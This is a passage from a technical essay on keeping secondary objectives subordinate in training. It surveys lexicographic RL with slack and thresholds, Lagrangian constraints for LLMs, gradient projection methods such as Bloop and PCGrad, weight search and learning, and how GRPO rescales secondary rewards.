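In the first environment, a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost when it is outside a safe region. LDQN, with a tolerance of 0.1 per cent of the best value, earned the most reward among the methods that learned fairly safe behaviour, and about as much as methods trained on reward alone. It still sometimes left the safe region, although a policy can earn a high reward without leaving it.

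The second environment is a grid with a goal and some unsafe squares, where a random push moves the agent in one step out of ten. Here LDQN, with a tolerance of 5 per cent, was the safest method and earned no reward, because it mostly stayed near the start. Under strict order, this is the right behaviour whenever every route to the goal carries some risk, however valuable the goal is. The two methods that adjust the policy directly earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the others.

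In the third, a car crosses a busy junction, gaining 10 for arriving and losing 1 for each collision. No method collided noticeably less often than an agent acting at random, but all of them learned to arrive more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. It should also warn designers who want the secondary objective to stay subordinate, because when an agent cannot learn the main objective, its options all look about equally good on it, and the secondary objective determines what the agent does.

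They also suggest using extra rewards to encode prior knowledge without risking the main objective, but leave this to future work. In a separate test on randomly generated problems, learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards, so adding such a reward may only modestly increase learning time.

### Thresholds and choices made step by step

Slack is relative to the best possible result. A designer can also set an absolute threshold, above which further gains on the main objective do not count. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) illustrates the difference with a traveller, who may want to arrive at most 20 per cent later than the earliest possible time, or within 30 minutes. With a threshold t, policy u beats policy v if min(u₁, t) is greater than min(v₁, t), or if the two are equal and u₂ is greater than v₂.

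Most algorithms that learn the values of actions rely on the Bellman equation, which defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The agent can then choose well at each step without remembering how it got there. This no longer holds with thresholds. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a driver who crosses the country on toll roads and wants the most enjoyable trip that a fixed budget allows. If a pleasant road costs 20 dollars, the driver should take it with 30 dollars left but not with 5, even from the same city. The best action depends on past spending, which the state (the current city) does not record.

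Slack causes a related problem, which Tercan and Prabhu show with a small maze. The main reward is R for reaching the goal, and the secondary objective is to avoid bad tiles. The direct route takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, while a detour of four steps avoids it. With R = 100 and γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 90 at the start and the detour 72.9, so the agent considers the detour only if the slack is at least 17.1. On the last square before the goal, entering the goal is worth 100, and walking into the wall first is worth 90. The slack must be less than 10 to rule out walking into the wall, so no slack meets both conditions.

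With a slack of 17.1, the agent may never reach the goal. It values walking into the wall at 90 because it assumes it will enter the goal on the next step, but then it faces the same choice with the same slack. The bound of Skalse and colleagues allows this, since 17.1/(1 − 0.9) is 171, more than the goal is worth. In general, both conditions can hold only if γ is below about 0.62, but designers usually set it close to 1. With a uniform threshold, the agent instead ignores the bad tiles. Because of discounting, only the step into the goal reaches the threshold, so the agent pursues the main objective everywhere else.

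The convergence condition of Skalse and colleagues avoids endless delay by requiring a tolerance too small to permit any real sacrifice. Tercan and Prabhu object that such an algorithm enforces strict order and cannot express how much a designer is willing to give up. They also describe the provably safe slacks in earlier work as generally too tight to be useful.

One of their remedies is to add the missing history to the state. If the state records both the city and the money left, an ordinary algorithm with a single reward can solve the driver's problem, and they prove that it ranks journeys in the intended order. This makes the set of states much larger. With several thresholds, the designer also has to find out which ones a policy can meet together, for example by solving a series of constrained problems.

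Their main proposal adjusts the policy directly instead of using action values. It improves the main objective until that objective reaches its threshold, then follows the gradient of the secondary objective, with the direction changed so that the main objective should not fall. In a maze where the main objective was to avoid bad tiles, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. When the main objective was to reach the goal, 4 of 10 did. The successful runs solved problems that the older algorithms could not, but the method is far from dependable, since it failed in more than half its runs on a small maze when the main objective was to reach the goal.

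The method's caution can also limit its gains on the secondary objective. On a simple two-function test with a main threshold of −0.5, it stopped at −0.450 on the main objective and −0.580 on the secondary one. When the researchers let it use up the unneeded margin, it reached −0.496 and −0.554, but it took a zigzag path because it repeatedly gave up too much of the main objective and had to correct course.

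### A weight that training adjusts

A designer can also state the slack as a constraint and let training find the weight. Suppose the aim is the lowest secondary loss S among models whose main loss M is at most M* + ε, where M* is the best main loss found so far. Constrained training attaches a Lagrange multiplier μ to the limit and works with the sum

S(θ) + μ(M(θ) − M* − ε)

It alternates between two updates. One moves the parameters θ a step against the gradient of this sum. The other changes the multiplier:

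μ ← max(0, μ + η(M(θ) − M* − ε))

where η is a step size. While the main loss is above its limit, μ rises and the main loss counts for more. When the main loss is below the limit, μ falls. Dividing the sum by μ shows that this is a weighted sum with λ = 1/μ, apart from a constant. The methods of Skalse and colleagues that adjust the policy directly work in this way. They optimise the main objective on a faster schedule, record the level it reaches, and then hold it near that level while improving the secondary one.

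Training with a constraint can fail to settle on any one of the three policies. To get the highest secondary reward with a main reward of at least 99, training compares secondary + μ(main − 99), which is μ for A, 6 for B and 50 − 4μ for C. A scores highest when μ is above 10 and C when it is below, so training never selects B. While the agent uses A, the main reward is 1 above the limit and μ falls. When μ drops below 10, the agent switches to C, the main reward is 4 below the limit, and μ rises four times as fast. The agent therefore spends about a fifth of its time on C, which reproduces the mixture with an average main reward of 99 and an average secondary reward of 10. But the designer ends up with either A or C, depending on when training stops.

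A neural network changes gradually instead of jumping between policies, but its training can circle in a similar way. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) reports that these alternating updates can make language model training unstable and sensitive to settings such as step sizes. It describes guaranteeing results for the final model, rather than for an average over training, as an open problem and sets out to solve it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves bounds on how far its result can violate the constraint. With its method, the designer does not need to know the best multiplier beforehand but still has to choose the constraint's limit.

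### Which objective goes into the constraint

A constraint takes priority over the objective, so a designer who expresses the belief as a constraint puts it above the main task instead of keeping it subordinate. If the designer requires a secondary reward of at least 7 and maximises the main reward, only C of the three policies qualifies, with a main reward of 95. This formulation does not limit how far the main reward can fall. If the designer requires a secondary reward of at least 60, no policy qualifies, and the multiplier on the belief grows without limit.

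Several recent methods for language models use this arrangement. *LACONIC* (2026) maximises task reward subject to an average budget of B tokens (the short pieces of text a model writes in). An answer of length L incurs a penalty of λ(L − B)/B, and λ is adjusted during training according to whether the average length exceeds the budget. If good answers need 1,500 tokens on average and the budget is 1,000, λ keeps rising until the answers get shorter, even if they also get worse. The designer may want this, since the budget is meant to reflect limits on delay and computing power, but it is a poor way to express a belief that good answers tend to be short.

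*Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains a model to detect unsupported statements and puts the designer's belief in a constraint, which requires the model to give similar verdicts on a statement and its paraphrases. The multiplier on the constraint increases whenever the verdicts differ too much. The constraint works against the main task when a supposed paraphrase changes the meaning enough to need a different verdict.

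*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead puts the main task in the constraint, shortening a model's answers subject to a minimum level of performance. While performance is above that minimum, the multiplier stays small and training reduces the length budget. The multiplier rises when performance falls below the minimum.

A model can meet an average constraint on the main task while failing on some examples if it does well enough on others, as the mixture of A and C does. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a separate constraint, with its own multiplier, for each training example. In one application, the model must give the preferred answer a higher probability than the alternatives by a fixed margin before training pursues a preference about length. Per-example constraints are hard to enforce in reinforcement learning, so *Leash* (2025) relaxes a length limit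 on every answer to a limit on the average.

Other methods for language models rank the objectives. *SPA* (2025) treats alignment as a lexicographic problem, for example with harmlessness first and helpfulness second, and trains on pairs of better and worse answers that approximate this order. The order is strictly guaranteed in the mathematical problem, but in the trained model it holds only as far as the approximation does.

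*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) ranks a model's answers to the same question by correctness, then by length in bins of a fixed width, and finally by the score of a reward model, which predicts what people prefer. Since an answer is either correct or not, ties on correctness are common, so length can affect the ranking without any slack on the main objective. The bins act as a slack on length. If they are 100 tokens wide, equally correct answers of 110 and 190 tokens tie on length, and the reward model's score determines their order. Unlike a slack measured from the shortest answer, though, the bins have fixed edges, so an answer of 195 tokens ranks above an equally correct one of 205 whatever their reward model scores.

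A designer can also try to build the order into a single reward. *HMPO* (2026) does so by rewarding brevity only when an answer is correct, but it gives zero reward to a correct answer that exceeds the length budget, the same as to a wrong one.

*EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a model to propose research ideas, uses a reward that departs further from the paper's description. Its checklist has five primary items and four secondary ones, each worth one point. The paper describes a strict hierarchy in which primary items come first, but its formula counts only the primary items when an idea meets at least four of them, and counts all nine otherwise. An idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones therefore scores 7, while an idea that meets all nine scores 5. The paper justifies counting secondary items early as a way to give the model more feedback at the start of training.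 A weighted sum with a weight of 0.2 on each secondary item would have given that feedback and still put primary items first, because the four secondary items together would add at most 0.8 points, less than one primary item.

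## Protecting the main task at each training step

A constraint corrects the main loss after it has risen too far. A designer can also act earlier with gradient surgery, which edits the secondary gradient at every training step so that it does not conflict with the main one. Most such methods come from multi-task learning and treat the tasks as equals. Hsieh and colleagues designed their method, Bloop, for cases where the main objective takes priority over a secondary one.

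### Removing the part that interferes

Let m be the gradient of the main loss at the current parameters and s the gradient of the secondary loss. Their dot product, m·s, is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is positive when the two gradients point partly the same way, negative when they conflict and zero when they are at right angles. A training step changes the parameters by −ηu, where η is the step size and u combines the two gradients:

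u = ωm + λs

For a small step, the main loss falls by about η(m·u). Training on the main loss alone uses u = m, which gives a fall of η|m|², where |m| is the length of m. Bloop requires the same fall, so m·u must equal |m|². Substituting u gives

ω = 1 − λ(m·s)/|m|²

and the update becomes

u = m + λ(s − (m·s/|m|²)m)

The outer brackets contain the secondary gradient without its component along m. This remainder is perpendicular to the main gradient, so to first order it does not affect the main loss. For example, let m = (1, 0), s = (−1, 1) and λ = 1. The weighted sum is (0, 1), and the main loss stops falling. Bloop removes (−1, 0) from s, which leaves (0, 1), and moves against (1, 1), so the main loss falls as fast as it would without the secondary objective.

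The projection protects the main task even when the two losses are exact opposites. In that case, the secondary gradient s equals −m, where m is the main gradient, so the projection removes all of s and training follows m for any value of λ. A weighted sum would give (1 − λ)m, so training would stop at λ = 1 and make the main loss worse at any higher weight.

When the delivery firm asked for a = 2 and b = 2, the weighted sum worsened the fit to the firm's records, but Bloop would not have. The main gradient in that model always points along (1, 1), so the projected secondary gradient can only raise one parameter and lower the other by the same amount. With Bloop, training ends at a = b = 1.5, where the main loss is zero.

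With projection, the designer also doesn't have to choose between a displaced solution and a long training run. In the two-parameter example of Hsieh and colleagues, where only the parameter a affects the main loss, the projected update is (a, λb). With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.5, b falls from 5 to below 0.05 in seven steps while a goes to zero. The weighted sum with λ = 0.01 needed 459 steps.

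The guarantee covers only small steps. If the main loss is ½(x² + y²) and the parameters are at (1, 0), a step of 0.1 against the main gradient lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.405. If a secondary gradient of length 1 also moves y by 0.1, the loss falls only to 0.41, because it curves upwards in that direction too. A step of 0.01 would make this extra 0.005 a hundred times smaller. Designers also commonly pass the update to an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step separately, so the secondary part may no longer be at right angles to the main gradient.

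### Noisy gradients

Calculating the full gradient at every step takes too much computation when the dataset is large, so training uses a mini-batch, a small random sample of examples. The mini-batch gradient equals the full gradient on average but can differ greatly from it on any one step.

This noise can make the projection useless. Suppose the noise is much larger than the true main gradient and equally likely to point in any direction. The projection then removes the component of s along a nearly random direction. In a model with p parameters there are p perpendicular directions, and on average the projection removes only 1/p of s. With ten million parameters, that is one ten-millionth. The average update is

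m + λ(1 − 1/p)s

which is the weighted sum again, with almost the same weight.

Hsieh and colleagues therefore project against a moving average of main gradients:

average ← (1 − ρ) × average + ρ × current mini-batch gradient

Most experiments use ρ = 0.01, which makes the average about 14 times less noisy than a single mini-batch gradient if the parameters barely move over the averaged steps. Only the projection uses the average, and the update still contains the main gradient from the current mini-batch.

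The average must follow the parameters as they change, so ρ should be larger than the step size. In a language-model experiment with λ = 0.2, setting ρ to 0.001 left the average out of date and made both losses worse. At ρ = 0.9, the average was so noisy that training closely followed the path of the weighted sum. Values of 0.01 and 0.1 gave different compromises between the two losses.

The researchers prove that the main gradient shrinks towards zero with plain gradient steps and suitable settings. The bound on its average squared length is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of steps, so making the bound ten times smaller takes ten thousand times as many steps.

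### Experiments with Bloop

Hsieh and colleagues compared Bloop with the weighted sum and two older methods, PCGrad and Dynamic Barrier. They varied λ for each method and recorded the resulting pairs of main and secondary loss. A method has a better trade-off if it reaches a lower secondary loss at the same main loss.

| Main task | Secondary objective | Bloop's trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise handwritten digits | Limit how sharply outputs can change with inputs | Better in training, less clearly on test data |
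| Classify ImageNet photographs | Keep the parameters small | Better in training and on test data |
| Classify a CIFAR-10 picture with a digit laid over it | Recognise the digit | Slightly better |
| Predict the next word in 30 million web texts | Do the same on 20,000 texts of higher quality | Much better, also on new texts |
| Translate 36 million English–German sentence pairs | Do the same on 10,000 pairs of higher quality | Much better, also on new sentences |
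| Classify ImageNet photographs | Classify CIFAR-10 pictures | No better |

In every experiment, PCGrad and Dynamic Barrier performed much like the weighted sum. Except when the two gradients agree strongly, the version of Dynamic Barrier that the researchers tested makes the same update Bloop would make if it used a single mini-batch instead of a moving average. The comparison therefore nearly isolates the effect of the moving average, and it supports the explanation that noise makes the projection ineffective. It does not explain why Bloop gained nothing from the average on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

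The researchers chose optimiser settings that suited the main loss alone and used them for all methods. This is convenient for a designer who has already tuned the main task, but a weighted sum might do better with its own settings.

### Using the secondary gradient only when it agrees

PCGrad adds the two gradients, but if they conflict, it first removes from each its component along the other. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) proposes a simpler test for cases where only the main task matters. Training uses the secondary gradient only if the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which has the same sign as their dot product, is not negative.

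The next table applies these methods to m = (1, 0) with λ = 1. The secondary gradient is (−1, 1) in the conflict case and (1, 1) in the agreement case. Each entry is the rate at which a loss falls, so a negative entry means that the loss rises. One-sided PCGrad edits only the secondary gradient.

| Method | Main loss, conflict | Secondary loss, conflict | Main loss, agreement | Secondary loss, agreement |
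|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main loss only | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| PCGrad | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| One-sided PCGrad | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Cosine test | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bloop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

PCGrad slows progress on the main task when the gradients conflict and stops it when they are exactly opposed, so it does not keep the secondary objective subordinate. Bloop protects the main task but also discards the secondary objective's help. With Bloop, the main loss falls at a rate of 1 when the gradients agree, though it could fall at 2. A designer who adds depth prediction because it should help the model divide images into objects would want that help, and either one-sided PCGrad or the cosine test keeps it.

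The cosine test discards harmless parts of the secondary gradient along with harmful ones. In the two-parameter example, if training starts at a = 0.5, b = 5, the gradients conflict over a, so the test rejects the whole secondary gradient and b stays at 5. If training starts at a = −0.5 with a step size of 0.1, the gradients agree for four steps, until a passes zero. By then b has fallen to 3.28, and it stays there. Bloop would bring b to zero from either start. With the cosine test, the choice between equally good solutions can therefore depend on where training began.

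Du and colleagues prove that with small enough steps their rule still reaches a local minimum of the main loss. They do not guarantee that it gets there sooner than training on the main loss alone, and in one of their toy examples it takes longer. They also tested the rule on pairs of yes-or-no tasks made from ImageNet categories. For similar categories, such as two kinds of multihull boat, the secondary task helped early in training, and all methods ended at about the same accuracy. For dissimilar ones, such as a traffic light and a rock python, adding the two losses reduced accuracy on the main task. The cosine test eventually restored that accuracy, but it did not start blocking the secondary gradient until around step 15,000. They suggest that noise in the estimated cosine may be one reason for the delay.

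### Blocking the secondary gradient altogether

A designer can avoid the question of whether the two gradients agree by keeping the secondary gradient from reaching the parameters that the main task uses. The secondary loss then trains only a small separate network, called a head, which takes the shared network's internal results as input.

*Wiring Matters* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The secondary task was to predict where the gripper would next touch an object, which the researchers believed would help the robot choose the right target. The simulator supplied the correct answers. A learned connection, the bridge, carried the prediction head's internal results back to the part of the model that chooses movements. The researchers compared versions of the model on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated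 tasks, with 500 trials for each of its four task groups.

| Version | Average success (%) | Success on tasks that depend most on the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No head | 93.1 | 90.6 |
| Secondary gradient reaches the shared network | 85.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient blocked, bridge starts at zero | 93.6 | 93.4 |
| Gradient blocked, bridge starts at random values | 96.2 | 96.2 |

With the secondary gradient unblocked, the model still succeeded every time on the object-recognition tasks, but its instruction following collapsed. An and colleagues report an even larger fall in preliminary runs, from 94 per cent to below 32 per cent. The labels were correct, so the gradient caused this damage even though the belief was true.

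Blocking the gradient prevented the collapse, but the head could then remain unused. Engineers often start a new connection at zero so that it cannot disturb a trained model. In this case the new connection, the bridge, stayed small because the model could already infer most of the information the head provided. The researchers tested a variant of the zero-start version by replacing the head's contribution with zeros after training. Success on the instruction-dependent tasks went from 94.8 to 95.6 per cent, a change within the noise. In preliminary experiments with a bridge that started at random values, the same replacement cut success by 28 points.

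An and colleagues trained each version with a single seed, and the unblocked version in the table comes from a preliminary configuration, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The fall from 90.6 to 62 per cent is too large to come from the choice of trials, but another seed might give a different number.

Supplying the belief directly can also harm the main task. When the researchers gave the model the correct contact map as an extra input image, average success fell from 94.0 to 88.3 per cent. They suggest that the model came to rely on the map instead of the instruction.

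### How often gradients conflict

In *AcrossVAM2.0*, Wu and Hong (2026) measured conflict between the gradients of a main and a secondary loss while adapting a text-to-video model. They trained 12.6 million of its five billion parameters. The main loss was the usual one for generating video, and the secondary loss trained the model to track points on visible surfaces from frame to frame. They used one-sided PCGrad to edit the secondary loss's gradient. Over the last 100 training steps, the gradients conflicted in 41.25, 57.5 and 52.5 per cent of updates for the three seeds. The average cosines between the gradients were +0.00163, −0.00386 and −0.00305.

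Wu and Hong conclude that each step needs editing because an average cosine near zero can hide frequent conflicts. But two unrelated noisy gradients would also produce that average and conflict about half the time. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports conflict in 53.8 per cent of cases between writing a report and satisfying clinical constraints, and treats this as confirmation that the tasks are inherently opposed. Without a comparison to chance, a rate so close to one half is weak evidence for that. The size of a conflict also matters. At a cosine of −0.01, projection removes a component only 1 per cent as long as the secondary gradient.

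It is unclear from the video results whether projection helped. Wu and Hong trained four versions with three seeds each. Compared with a model trained further on the main loss alone, the version with projection reduced a measure of tracking error by 0.0071 on average, and the same design without projection reduced it by 0.0085. Only the version with projection kept the pictures at least as sharp as the comparison model's in all three runs. However, its videos were further from real ones than the comparison model's were, at 0.202 against 0.182 on a standard measure of distance. The researchers did not calculate this distance for the version without projection, so whether projection reduced the harm is unknown.

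Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradient conflict affects performance in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* They trained 63 small models both to answer questions about coloured grids and to draw grids from descriptions, using seven ways of combining the gradients. Conflict a quarter of the way through training was only weakly related to final performance. Removing progressively more of the conflict, with everything else held fixed, did not change performance. The average of the two accuracies was 0.814 for the plain sum of the gradients and 0.820 for a version of PCGrad. MGDA, which computes a step intended to improve all tasks at once, scored only 0.694 because its models answered far fewer questions correctly. The experiment ran on a laptop and treated both tasks as equally important, so it provides little evidence about large models,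 but it shows that conflict can be common without doing measurable harm.

### Whether a tuned weight does as well

Two studies in 2022 questioned whether gradient surgery improves on a weighted sum. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad, MGDA and several similar methods with a plain sum in which every task has weight 1, using three image benchmarks and a set of simulated robot tasks. When the plain sum was trained with standard measures against overfitting, such as weight decay and early stopping, no other method consistently beat it. PCGrad was about 35 times slower than the plain sum on CelebA, a benchmark with 40 questions about photographs of faces, because it computes a separate gradient for every question. On a benchmark of street scenes it took only 30 per cent longer.

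Kurin and colleagues also prove that PCGrad is equivalent to a weighted sum whose weights change during training. Removing the component of s that conflicts with m means adding a positive multiple of m, so the step still combines the two gradients. They suggest that such methods help mainly by stopping short of the lowest training loss, which reduces overfitting, and that techniques that need less computation do this too.

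Bloop with exact gradients is also a weighted sum with changing weights, as the formula for ω shows. In the two-parameter example with λ = 1, ω is 100 when a reaches 0.01. A fixed weight of λ = 0.01 gives the same ratio of weights and nearly the same solution. Bloop's advantage in this example is speed, because b moves a hundred times more slowly with the fixed weight at the same step size.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, varied the weights instead of fixing them at 1. They trained 54 weighted-sum models to translate English into French and Chinese, using different weights and learning rates. PCGrad and the other methods only reached points on the trade-off curve that these models had already traced. In most runs, the weights these methods implied barely changed, so the methods behaved like weighted sums with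 fixed weights. When the researchers replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had far fewer examples, some weighted sums did best on both languages at once, and no other method matched them.

Xin and colleagues attribute many reported gains over the weighted sum to poor tuning of the weighted sum itself. On the translation tasks, trying only three widely spaced learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the seed. On CelebA, earlier papers reported error rates of 8.71 to 9.99 per cent for the weighted sum. When Xin and colleagues ran both methods, the weighted sum had an error rate of 9.23 per cent and PCGrad 9.35. Computing a separate gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5, and using the same time to train a larger model improved both tasks.

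Kurin and colleagues found equal weights sufficient on the street scenes, but Xin and colleagues got most of their best models there by giving one task a weight below 0.2. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that trying so many weights takes a lot of computation, so a designer has some reason to want a method that works without a search.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) offered a theoretical reply. It proved that in linear networks too small to fit every task, weighted sums generally cannot reach all the best compromises, in particular balanced ones. In the paper's experiments, specialised methods found balanced solutions that no weighted sum did. However, the counterexample has three tasks. With two tasks in the same model, the possible results form an ellipse, and some weight reaches each of the best compromises on it. This limitation therefore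 does not affect a designer with one main and one secondary objective in that setting, though it can matter when there are several beliefs to add. Hu and colleagues also note that if the network is large enough to fit every task, any positive weights reach the best result on all of them.

The case against PCGrad is strong, since even Hsieh and colleagues, who were promoting their own method, found PCGrad no better than a weighted sum. The case for Bloop is less settled. Kurin and Xin published two years before it appeared, and neither tested a method that projects against averaged gradients. Hsieh and colleagues compared Bloop with weighted sums at many values of λ, but they did not tune the learning rate for each method, the kind of omission Xin and colleagues warn about. *GCond* (2025), which combines PCGrad with gradients accumulated over several batches, reports 4.5 per cent better ImageNet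 accuracy than its baselines. This fits the idea that less noise makes projection more useful, but GCond also resolves conflicts differently, so averaging may not account for the whole gain.

### What projection leaves free

These edits all protect the main loss, which by definition does not change along a flat direction. Near a main optimum, the main gradient has almost no component along such a direction, so projection removes almost none of the secondary gradient along it. Hsieh and colleagues show that Bloop can stop only where the main gradient is close to zero and moving along the flat directions would no longer lower the secondary loss, to first order. They intend this, because Bloop is meant to find the main optimum with the lowest secondary loss while limiting harm to the main loss.

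The delivery firm can therefore use Bloop and still get the wrong model. Suppose it adds the drivers' estimate of two minutes per light as the secondary loss (b − 2)². After projection, each secondary step changes a and b by equal and opposite amounts, so the fit to the records improves exactly as fast as it would without the estimate. For any positive λ, training ends with a main loss of zero at a = 1, b = 2, the same model that the weighted sum produced.

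## How the weight is set and why it may not hold

The designer must choose λ for both projection and the weighted sum. Designers usually train the model once with each of several values and keep the value that gives the best main-task performance on held-out data. They can also have λ adjusted automatically during training. Both approaches set λ by its effect on the main task, so they can detect harm to that task but not selection or substitution. In reinforcement learning of language models, the training method may also rescale the rewards and give the secondary one far more influence than λ suggests.

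### Searching for a weight

A designer can search for a good weight without a theory of how the secondary objective works. The search is reliable only if the held-out examples resemble the cases the designer cares about and changing the weight affects the score more than measurement noise does. If the noise is larger, the search picks whichever model scored highest by chance. For example, if ten weights all produce models that are 90 per cent accurate, and each model is tested on a separate sample of 1,000 questions, the highest score will be about 91.5 per cent on average.

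The search also takes many more training runs when the designer has several beliefs to add. The best value of one weight can depend on the others, so the designer has to test combinations. Trying five values for each weight takes five runs for one secondary objective, 25 for two and 3,125 for five.

The delivery firm cannot use a search to choose the weight. Suppose it holds back some of its records, all from streets with one light per kilometre, and trains models with various weights λ on the drivers' estimate. Every model fits the held-back records perfectly, including the one trained with λ = 0, but any positive λ doubles the model's errors on the motorway. Testing on a few held-back motorway trips would reveal this, though a firm that had such trips could train on them instead.

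### Learning the weight from held-out examples

Navon and colleagues replace the search with AuxiLearn, a method that trains λ along with the model. AuxiLearn sets aside some of the training examples and trains the model on the rest by minimising M + λS. At intervals, it adjusts λ in whichever direction lowers the main loss on the examples set aside.

To find that direction, the method has to predict how a change in λ would change the trained model. Near λ = 0, the earlier approximation d ≈ −λH⁻¹g gives the answer. If h is the gradient of the main loss on the examples set aside, raising λ slightly changes that loss at a rate of

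−hᵀH⁻¹g

A negative rate means that the secondary objective helps. AuxiLearn uses a version of this formula that also covers larger weights, and it approximates H⁻¹ because computing it exactly is not feasible for a large network. Navon and colleagues point out that the relevant quantity is H⁻¹g, which describes how far the secondary objective would move the parameters. The cosine test of Du and colleagues uses only the gradient g.

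Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and its main loss is lowest at x = 1 on the training examples, because of noise, but at x = 0.8 on the held-out examples. If the designer believes that x is small and adds ½x², weighted by λ, to a main loss of ½(x − 1)², training gives x = 1/(1 + λ). AuxiLearn brings λ to 0.25, which gives x = 0.8. If the designer instead believes that x is near 2, any positive weight moves x away from 0.8, so AuxiLearn reduces λ to zero.

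With the drivers' estimate, however, λ keeps its starting value. Once the model fits the firm's records, it also fits the ones set aside, so h and the rate are both zero whatever the secondary objective is. Any positive starting value produces the drivers' model.

AuxiLearn also relies on the numbers it learns not overfitting the examples set aside. Navon and colleagues show that this can fail with a single learned number, using a classifier that gives a point x one label when cos(Wx) is positive and the other label when it is not. A large W makes the cosine change sign so quickly that, for suitably chosen points, some W fits any given set of labels. The secondary loss is (φ − W)², and the method learns the target φ rather than the weight on this loss. The method can arrive at a φ that leads training to a perfect fit on both the training examples and those set aside, even if the labels are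 random.

In the main experiment, the model had to identify 200 species of bird from photographs. The secondary tasks were to predict 312 attributes, such as head colour, that non-experts can label. A search could not cover 312 weights, one for each task. The table gives the percentage of test photographs the model identified correctly.

| Method | 5 labelled photographs per species | 10 labelled photographs per species |
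|---|---|---|
| Main task only | 35.5 | 54.8 |
| Equal weights | 41.5 | 55.4 |
| Learned weights | 41.7 | 54.8 |
| Learned weights, computed by a deep linear network | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| Learned nonlinear combination | 47.1 | 59.0 |

Simply learning the weights did no better than making them equal. A deep linear network can express only the same weighted sums, but its extra layers can make the weights easier to train. The researchers attribute at least part of the improvement to this. The nonlinear combination in effect gives each photograph its own set of weights. On a second task, dividing photographs of rooms into objects, simple learned weights did slightly better than equal ones.

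### Dividing a fixed weight among several beliefs

Shi, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *Auxiliary Task Reweighting for Minimum-data Learning*, instead treat the secondary tasks as a prior, which makes some parameter settings more plausible before the model sees any data for the main task. This works because adding losses multiplies probabilities when each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to some data. They look for the weights that bring this prior closest to the true distribution of good parameter settings for the main task, because a closer prior reduces the amount of main-task data that training needs.

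Nobody knows that distribution, so they use the main training data as a stand-in and compare gradients. With main gradient m and secondary gradients s₁ to s_K, the method chooses weights α₁ to α_K that minimise

|m − α₁s₁ − … − α_K s_K|²

on average over the parameter settings that training visits while the researchers add noise to it. This assumes that few settings suit the secondary tasks and also fit the main training data by accident.

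The weights cannot be negative and must add up to K, the number of secondary tasks. The method therefore only divides a fixed total, and the designer must still decide how much the secondary tasks should count overall. With a single secondary task, the weight is always 1. Because the total is fixed, the method can also give weight to a harmful task. If m = (1, 0), s₁ = (1, 0) and s₂ = (−1, 0), the method sets the weights to 1.5 and 0.5, since 1.5s₁ + 0.5s₂ = m. Weights of 1 and 0 would also produce m, but they do not add up to 2.

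When labelled data are scarce, the method can work as well as a search for the best weights. Shi and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures with 4,000 labels and added two secondary tasks that need no labels, such as recognising how far a picture has been rotated. The test error was 15.7 per cent with equal weights, 13.8 per cent after a search and 13.7 per cent with their method, which needed only one training run. In another experiment, the main task was to recognise a five o'clock shadow in photographs of faces, and the five secondary tasks with the highest weights included recognising moustaches, sideburns and goatees.

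If the delivery firm used this method, λ would be 1 and the firm would get the drivers' model. Like a search and AuxiLearn, the method compares the drivers' estimate with the firm's records, which contain no information about how long a light delays a van. So the firm could not use any of the three to find out that its model had learned how long the waits felt.

### How GRPO rescales a secondary reward

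In reinforcement learning, the weight the designer writes down may differ from the one that takes effect. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a widely used method for training language models. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer earns a total of r + λq. Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be 1 for a short answer and 0 for a long one. GRPO turns the totals into advantages:

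advantage = (total − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

Take four wrong answers, two of them short. Their totals are λ, λ, 0 and 0, and the mean is λ/2. Every total lies λ/2 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also λ/2. The short answers get

(λ − λ/2) / (λ/2) = 1

and the long ones get −1. The weight has cancelled, so λ = 0.001 pushes the model towards short wrong answers as hard as λ = 1 does. Some versions of GRPO divide the squared deviations by three instead of four when they compute the standard deviation. The advantages are then 0.87 and −0.87, again for any positive weight.

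The next table gives the difference in advantage between a short and a long answer that are equally correct.

| Group of four answers | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong, two short | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All correct, two short | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and short, correct and long, wrong and short, wrong and long | 1.41 | 0.89 | 0.20 |

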